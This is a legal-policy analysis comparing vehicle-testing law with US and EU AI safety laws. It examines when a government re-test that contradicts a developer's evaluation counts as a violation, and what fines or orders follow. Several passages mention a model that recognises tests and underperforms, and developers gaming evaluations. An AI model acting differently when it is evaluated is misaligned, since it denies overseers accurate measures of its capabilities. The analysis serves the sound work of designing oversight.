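Car regulators can treat some conflicting results as violations because they have a fixed official test, a tolerance for error and separate rules against deception, while AI testing has only some of these.

The most obvious gap is that American AI laws don't specify an official test. Chrysler and NHTSA disagreed about a few inches in the position of a block, but Standard 210 otherwise specified the force and timing. Without any specified test, an AI developer and a government could disagree about nearly everything. The developer's own recorded procedure could serve as the official test if the developer had to file it in advance. A government would rerun that procedure exactly before trying anything harder, and the developer would have little basis for claiming lack of notice because it wrote the procedure. However, a developer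 might write a test that favors itself, as Chrysler presumably would have done by placing the block against the seat back, so someone independent would need to approve the procedure first.

NHTSA's presumption that a car must pass at every setting would not work for AI, because nobody can try every possible prompt the way a tester can cover a seat belt's limited range of positions. A rule could instead count only results obtained within set limits, such as ten attempts per task, a stated set of tools and $10,000 of computing.

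AI tests also don't meet a strict reading of the 1972 definition of objectivity, because a model's answers vary and marking them often takes judgement. They fit Miller's looser definition, that a result must be measurable, much better. Testers could come closer to the strict definition by all using the same version of the AI model that marks the answers, much as NHTSA could have set a single design for the dummy. They could also each test the same open-weight model first. If that model scored 30 percent in the developer's set-up and 38 percent in the government's, they would know that the set-ups differed before they argued about the new model. This check is imperfect, since a set-up that brings out the best in one model may not suit another.

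A tolerance is easier to set because testers can calculate the part needed to cover chance variation. In the invented hacking test with a threshold of 20 percent, two standard errors on 200 tasks come to nearly 6 points, so a rule might fail only models that score above 26 percent. But a model with a true success rate of 25 percent would then pass about two times in three. With 2,000 tasks, the tolerance would shrink to under 2 points, and the same model would almost always fail. The rule should therefore tie the tolerance to the number of tasks, or developers will have a reason to run small tests.

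Regulators can also obtain cars more easily than AI models. The EPA tests about 15 percent of car models each year before they go on sale, using vehicles that manufacturers provide, and it also checks cars already in use. Ordinary customer access to an AI model isn't enough to repeat a test. If the developer or a trusted third party kept a sealed copy of the tested weights, officials could at least check later that both sides had tested the same model.

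California and New York already ban some false statements by developers, but neither requires a list like the one Volkswagen had to file. An equivalent rule would require developers to disclose anything they know of that could make a model behave differently in a test. This might include training on the test questions, applying stricter filters to evaluators' accounts or giving evaluators a different version of the model. A developer that hid one of these would break the rule even if its model turned out to be harmless. The rule would work less well for a model that has learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, because the developer might not know.

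The two clearest lessons from car law also conflict. Chrysler's cases support using a published test that companies can repeat, but Volkswagen's software recognised a published test. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA responded by adding screening for defeat devices to its checks. For AI, a government could publish the rules for choosing and marking tasks but keep the tasks themselves secret until the test. Developers could then practise on similar tasks and estimate their score in advance, but they couldn't prepare the model for the exact questions.

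## When a difference in results becomes a violation

Under the main laws and bills, a developer does not commit a violation just because a government test contradicts its own. The state has to connect the difference to another duty, such as following the safety protocol or telling the truth about a test. How easily it can do that depends on the wording of the law, the cause of the difference and what the developer did after learning of it.

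California's SB 1047 let the Attorney General sue for "a violation of this chapter", but no duty in the chapter depended on a government re-test. The developer had to assess its model and make the procedure repeatable, but another tester's score had no legal effect of its own. New York's 2025 act, as recorded in AGORA, works the same way.

The FRONTIER Act allows for conflicting results, because the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may order another assessment to check an earlier one. But under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a developer breaks that provision by failing to obtain the assessment, not by doing badly in it. The bill fines very large developers for failing to hire a licensed evaluator (an IVO), give it access, answer its reports or publish them, but does not list an unfavourable finding among the grounds for these fines.

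The invented hacking test shows what the state would have to prove. The developer promised stronger safeguards if its model solved more than 20 percent of a pool of tasks. The developer measured 15 percent on 200 tasks and released the model without the stronger safeguards. The government then measured 23 percent on another 200 tasks.

### Five routes to a violation

| What the state alleges | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
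|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate test record | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Failure to follow the protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lack of reasonable care | Yes | Similar duty | No | No |
| False or misleading statement | Only if another state law forbids it | Yes, if knowing | Yes, unless reasonable and in good faith | Yes, usually only if knowing |
| Release despite unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |

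**An inadequate test record.** The state would have to show that a competent outsider could not repeat the procedure from what the developer wrote down. The 23 percent is at most a clue. Suppose the record doesn't mention that the model had only one attempt per task, and officials following it allow two. That omission explains the difference in results and is also the violation. If the record did state the limit and officials chose to allow two attempts, the same difference would not show that the record was inadequate.

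The clause's allowance for what is "reasonably possible" would hardly excuse leaving out the number of attempts. California's Attorney General might have had trouble finding the omission, because SB 1047 gave the office access on request to the full protocol and the auditor's report, but not to the test record. The office would have needed a subpoena or an auditor who noticed the omission.

**Failure to follow the protocol.** This is the only route that every text offers without special conditions, and it depends heavily on how the developer worded its promise. Here are three versions:

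- "We will add safeguards if our pre-release test shows more than 20 percent." The test showed 15 percent, so the developer kept its promise.
- "We will add safeguards if the model can solve more than 20 percent of the pool." This promise concerns the model's real ability, so the government's result is evidence of a breach.
- "We will add safeguards if any credible test shows more than 20 percent." The government's result triggers the promise, and the developer breaks it by doing nothing after it learns of the result.

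The second version would be the hardest to judge. In a civil case, the state normally has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. Based on the government's test alone, and starting with no view either way, there is about an 84 percent chance that the model's true rate is above 20 percent. Pooling both tests gives a rate of 19 percent, and the chance falls to about 30 percent. The outcome would therefore depend on whether the court pools the results. Pooling makes sense if both sides used the same procedure, but much less sense if the government got a higher score by allowing the model a second attempt, because the lower score then reflects a weaker test.

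**Lack of reasonable care.** SB 1047 required reasonable care in both testing and safeguards. New York's 2025 act required "appropriate safeguards", which a court might have read in much the same way. Under either text, much would depend on why the results differed. If the difference was due to chance, the developer was not careless. If it arose because only the other test allowed a second attempt, the state could call an expert to say that any careful developer would have allowed one, since a real attacker can try again. If the model held back because it recognised the test, the court would want to know whether the logs contained signs of this and whether anyone had read them.

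SB 1047 listed four considerations for the court, all "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer investigated and documented the risks. A good protocol would therefore have helped the developer's case but not guaranteed that it would win. The bill also required developers to re-evaluate their safeguards every year, but a careful company would do so sooner after officials reported a result of 23 percent. Ignoring the officials' letter a month after release could be careless even if the developer had been careful until then.

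A difference in results can become a violation if the developer made a false or misleading statement. "Our model solved 15 percent of the tasks in our test" remains true whatever the government finds. "Our model is below the danger threshold" is riskier, because it is a claim about the model that the government's results could contradict. Even the 15 percent statement would be misleading if the developer had tried twenty set-ups, got up to 24 percent and published only the lowest score.

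Laws differ in what the state must prove about the developer's state of mind. New York's 2025 act banned false statements and misleading omissions in or about the required documents only if the developer made them knowingly. The current act, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops "knowingly" and covers any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes it. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but doesn't specify who has to prove that. The exemption probably protects the company's original announcement of 15 percent. The company would find it much harder to rely on the exemption if it repeated the claim after seeing the government's result and didn't mention that result.

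Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may not *knowingly* state something inaccurate or "convey a false impression" in the public report on a new model. This rule does not cover claims made in an interview. A very large developer also faces fines for a "material misrepresentation or omission" in the report it sends to the Under Secretary after an IVO's assessment. For these fines, the bill does not require the developer to have known about the problem, and it makes no exception for good faith. If an IVO had measured the 23 percent, leaving it out of that report could be riskier for the company than publishing the 15 percent was.

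SB 1047's clause on false statements was weak because it covered only statements about the protocol, and only those that another state law already prohibited. But a senior officer also had to sign a yearly statement of compliance that gave the outcome of the risk assessment, with the first due within 30 days of release.

**Release despite unreasonable risk.** Neither SB 1047's ban on unsafe release nor the one in New York's 2025 act mentions what the developer knew. A company that tested honestly could therefore still have broken either one, though a court might consider what the company could have known when deciding whether a risk was "unreasonable".

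The state would have to show that a model that solves 23 percent of these exercises could plausibly contribute to a disaster on the scale the law describes, and that the safeguards in place left too much of that risk. Exceeding the developer's own threshold by 3 points doesn't show this, because the developer may have set the threshold cautiously. If the threshold was too high, even a model that solves 15 percent could pose an unreasonable risk.

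New York's version also counted only harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. So the ban probably wouldn't apply if a criminal gang used the model to plan an attack, then carried it out themselves without such weapons. SB 1047, by contrast, explicitly covered a model that gives "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

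### Fines and court orders

| Text | Maximum fine | What triggers it | Court orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 10 percent of the computing cost of training, then 30 percent | A violation that causes injury, death or property loss, or is an imminent threat to public safety | For any violation |
| RAISE Act as passed | $10 million, then $30 million | Any breach of the developer's duties | Yes |
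| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million, then $3 million | Missing or inadequate document, false statement, unreported incident, or breach of the framework | None named |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Much the same | None named |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day | Breach of the transparency duties or the listed IVO duties | Yes |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intentional or negligent breach | The Commission can restrict or recall the model |

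Under SB 1047, the developer in the example would probably not have paid a fine, because nobody has been hurt and a score 3 points over the threshold is not obviously an imminent threat. But the Attorney General could have asked a court to order the developer to complete the test record, add the promised safeguards or withdraw the model, because the bill made court orders available without proof of harm. The bill also allowed the state to recover damages, including punitive damages in cases of malice, oppression or fraud.

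This division sensibly lets the state act before a disaster without letting it collect millions over missing paperwork. But a developer could neglect its test record for years and risk only an order to start keeping one. If nobody had saved the logs, the order might achieve little, since a court can't recover them.

SB 1047's fines would have grown with the cost of a model's computing. For the cheapest model it covered, with $100 million of computing, the maximum fines of 10 and 30 percent would have been $10 million and $30 million, the same as in New York's 2025 act. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, California's maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million, while New York's would still have been $10 million. However, New York's fine did not depend on harm, so a poor test record alone could have led to a fine.

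Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the 2026 amendment cut New York's fines to a tenth. Governor Hochul explained the rewrite by saying that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the signing memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair criticism of "unreasonable risk" and perhaps of "sufficient detail". It is a weaker reason for cutting the fines, since lawmakers could have made the duties more specific without changing the fines.

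It is less clear whether New York can still get a court order. Gluck lists injunctions among the remedies in the amended act, but the codified section, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), provides only for civil penalties and rules out private lawsuits under the act. The amended act leaves existing remedies in place, and the attorney general has a general power under New York's Executive Law to seek orders against businesses that repeatedly break the law. One disputed test result would be a poor basis for using that power.

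The FRONTIER Act's fines look similar to California's, but the Act counts every day as a separate violation. A misleading report that stayed online for 30 days could bring fines of up to $30 million, and one that stayed up for a year could bring up to $365 million. The federal Attorney General could sue, as could state attorneys general who have signed up to receive the relevant reports. But the list of IVO duties that carry fines omits some that matter in a dispute over results, such as keeping the materials behind an assessment for five years and showing them to federal officials on request. The Attorney General could still ask a court to enforce those duties.

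In the European Union, a conflicting result can lead more directly to a penalty. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, if the Commission's own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request that the developer reduce the risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows a fine if the developer intentionally or negligently fails to comply, and also for refusing access to the model or giving misleading answers to a formal request for information. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum for a company with $20 billion in annual turnover is $600 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, penalties for a single continuing violation would take 600 days to reach that amount.

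### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act only over an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. The process is quick:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the Secretary finds that the danger leaves no time.
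2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must share all the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it.
3. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and needs a new finding for each renewal.
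4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day. Wilful violators could also face a criminal fine and up to ten years in prison.

Rep. Trahan's office stresses in its summary that the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order. This protects the developer less than it seems to, because the Secretary also makes the final decision after the hearing. A court can set aside a final order only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, so by then the developer has to show what is wrong with the order. The developer also can't challenge a provisional order in court until there is a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A company with a harmless model could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge looks at the evidence. Supporters can reply that a slower process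 would be useless in a real emergency.

A score of 23 percent would not be enough for such an order. The Secretary would need evidence of an impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Even then, the order could be narrower than a complete suspension. The bill lets the Secretary make a restriction depend on whether specified safeguards are present, so an order could ban the model only until the developer adds the stronger safeguards it promised.

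If the Secretary has published testing methods relevant to the danger, officials must apply them in a technical assessment before making the finding. This would help a developer compare the government's 23 percent with its own result. But if the Secretary has published no relevant methods, officials don't have to do this assessment, which gives them a mild reason to keep their methods unpublished.

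The bill, which is not yet law, would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If officials informally blocked a release on that ground, the developer could sue. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, and that leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump on September 29, one of several voluntary measures. Florida has tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

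### The sworn certificate in SB 1047's first draft

The version of SB 1047 that Senator Wiener introduced in February 2024 would have put developers at much greater legal risk from a conflicting result. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. The developer had to leave a margin for safety, allow for post-training modification, and certify the basis for its conclusion to a new state office under penalty of perjury.

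Suppose that solving 20 percent of the hacking tasks counted as a hazardous capability. The developer's result was 15 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 20 percent, so its own test hardly rules out that the model is close to the threshold. The government could have challenged the certificate without running a test, and the 23 percent result would have made the challenge much stronger. If the certificate had failed, the developer would also have lost its exemption and could have been in breach of every duty it had skipped.

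Perjury would have been hard to prove because it requires a knowingly false statement. The draft also forgave a good-faith error if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. A developer that caught its own mistake early could have used this exemption, but a government re-test after release would usually have come too late for the developer to qualify.

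The certificate had a reasonable purpose. A developer whose model solved 1 percent of the tasks could have signed it with little doubt and saved a lot of work. But it forced a yes-or-no answer on models near the line, which was a weakness. It might also have discouraged some testing, since a developer that never tried a second attempt would have fewer unfavorable results to lie about.

Legislators later removed both the certificate and the threat of perjury. The final bill required the officer to assess, in a yearly statement, the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent grave harm. The officer could truthfully write that the model scored 15 percent and that its true rate might be above 20 percent. A later government score of 23 percent would not make that statement false.

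### Five rules for a future law

Lawmakers could give conflicting results a legal effect of their own. They have at least five ways to do this, and under each one a different party bears the harm when a test is wrong.

The simplest rule would make it a violation to offer a model without the promised safeguards once a government test puts the model over the threshold. The developer would then bear the risk of test error. A model with a true rate of 18 percent would still fail about one government test in five, and if five agencies each tested it, at least one would fail it about two times in three. To keep the chance of failing a single test to about one in twenty, the developer would need a model with a true rate of about 16 percent.

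Lawmakers might well want developers to keep such a margin. The rule also gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, because a low score on their own tests is no defence and they would want to find any problem before the government does. The easiest way to game the rule is to weaken the promise. Developers write their own thresholds, so they might raise 20 percent to 40 or remove the number. A developer could also benefit from a model that performs worse when it recognises a test.

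A violation could instead require a difference larger than chance would usually produce, with the government's score exceeding the developer's by more than two standard errors. In the example, the difference of 8 points is just over the limit of 7.8. It would have been just under the limit if the developer's model had solved 31 tasks instead of 30 in the developer's own test.

A developer would rarely violate this rule through bad luck in a single comparison, but with ten comparisons per model, there is about a one in five chance that at least one crosses the limit by luck. The bigger problem is that a violation depends on how much the results disagree, not on how dangerous the model is. A developer that measured 2 percent when the government measured 12 would be in violation, even though both scores are far below the threshold. If they measured 19 and 24 percent, there would be no violation,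 even though the public would bear the risk.

This rule is also the easiest to game by testing less. If the developer ran only 20 tasks and its model solved three, it would still report 15 percent, but the result would be so uncertain that the government would have to measure about 33 percent before the difference counted. A law could prevent this by setting a minimum number of tasks, but it would still have to deal with differences in elicitation. A government that allows the model more attempts can easily get a result that differs by more than chance would explain, even if no one has done anything wrong.

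Under a duty to explain, the developer would have, say, 30 days to explain the difference and support the explanation with evidence. It would break the law if it stayed silent, lied or gave an explanation it couldn't support. This is much fairer to a developer whose result differs for an innocent reason. But the delay puts the public at risk, because a dangerous model may stay in use while the two sides correspond.

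A developer could game this rule with technical-sounding explanations that are hard to check, as Volkswagen did when regulators questioned its diesel emissions. For example, a developer could say that its prompts were different, which is nearly always true but may explain very little. A developer with poor records could truthfully say that it doesn't know what happened. So the law would also need to require a replicable record and specify what counts as an explanation. It could, for instance, require the developer to run the government's set-up on its own tasks and show how much of the difference disappears.

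The FRONTIER Act has a similar requirement for very large developers. If an IVO finds that its earlier favourable conclusion no longer holds, the developer has seven days to tell the IVO what it will do, and 21 days to send the Under Secretary its response with the IVO's opinion. The developer has to describe its plans but doesn't have to explain why the earlier result was wrong.

**Time to correct.** Under this rule, the developer would be in violation only if it failed to add safeguards or withdraw the model by a deadline. Honest developers would lose little from a mistaken government result beyond the cost of unneeded safeguards. The public would be exposed to any real risk until the deadline. The rule hardly works for an open-weight model, since the developer can't correct copies others have downloaded.

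It also rewards developers for waiting until someone catches them. Suppose thorough testing costs $2 million and the government re-tests one model in four. A developer that tests only after the government finds a problem spends at most $500,000 per model on average. The first draft of SB 1047 reduced this incentive by making the developer stop operating the model until it complied. A law could also offer extra time only to developers with a complete test record.

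**A third laboratory could settle disagreements.** If the developer and the government got conflicting results, an independent laboratory would run the test again, and its result would be final. This spreads the errors more evenly but doesn't remove them. The table compares three of the rules, assuming that everyone uses the same procedure on 200 fresh tasks and that the laboratory checks every government score above 20 percent.

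| Rule | Chance of a violation if the true rate is 18 percent | Chance of a violation if the true rate is 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Any crossing of the threshold | 20 percent | 94 percent |
| A difference beyond chance | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| Third laboratory confirms the crossing | 4 percent | 88 percent |

The referee cuts the number of false accusations to a fifth and still confirms most violations by models clearly over the limit. It does worse with close cases, and would miss a model with a true rate of 22 percent almost half the time.

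The calculation also assumes that the two sides agree on the procedure, which is often what they are arguing about. If the developer allows one attempt and the government two, the laboratory has to choose, and that choice may decide the case before anyone runs the model. A developer could game the rule by pushing for a friendly laboratory, delaying access to the weights, or spending little on its first test because it expects only the referee's result to count. Making the losing side pay for the third test would discourage this a little, but the bill would be small for a large AI company.

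### Combining the rules

A developer that runs no tests has no results for the government's results to contradict. A law that punished discrepancies between the two without requiring a minimum amount of testing could therefore leave the least careful developer in the safest legal position.

With such a minimum in place, the rules would probably work better in sequence. In the example, the government's 23 percent would not be a violation, but it would start a 30-day period in which the developer had to hand over its record and explain the difference, with the promised safeguards switched on. If the explanation was that the government had allowed a second attempt, officials and the developer would argue about whether attackers get one too. If they still disagreed about the measurement, a third laboratory would repeat the test under conditions the law had set in advance. The developer would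 face a fine for hiding its record, lying about the cause or refusing to act on the final result.

This could lose an honest developer some money and perhaps some customers, because stronger safeguards also block legitimate requests. That seems reasonable for 30 days when the alternative is to leave a possibly dangerous model unprotected. It would be less reasonable if the dispute lasted longer, so the third laboratory would need a deadline too.

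If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, states would have little room to adopt such a system, because the bill bars them from imposing new duties concerning the disclosure of test results, methods and thresholds, or outside access to models for evaluation. States could still enforce general laws against fraud and deceptive advertising, including against a company that lied about its 15 percent. The Under Secretary could create part of the system by rule, because the bill calls for regulations on when corrective action is mandatory. But the bill doesn't clearly set a fine for ignoring such a regulation, so Congress would need to add one if it wanted to fine developers for each day they missed the deadline.
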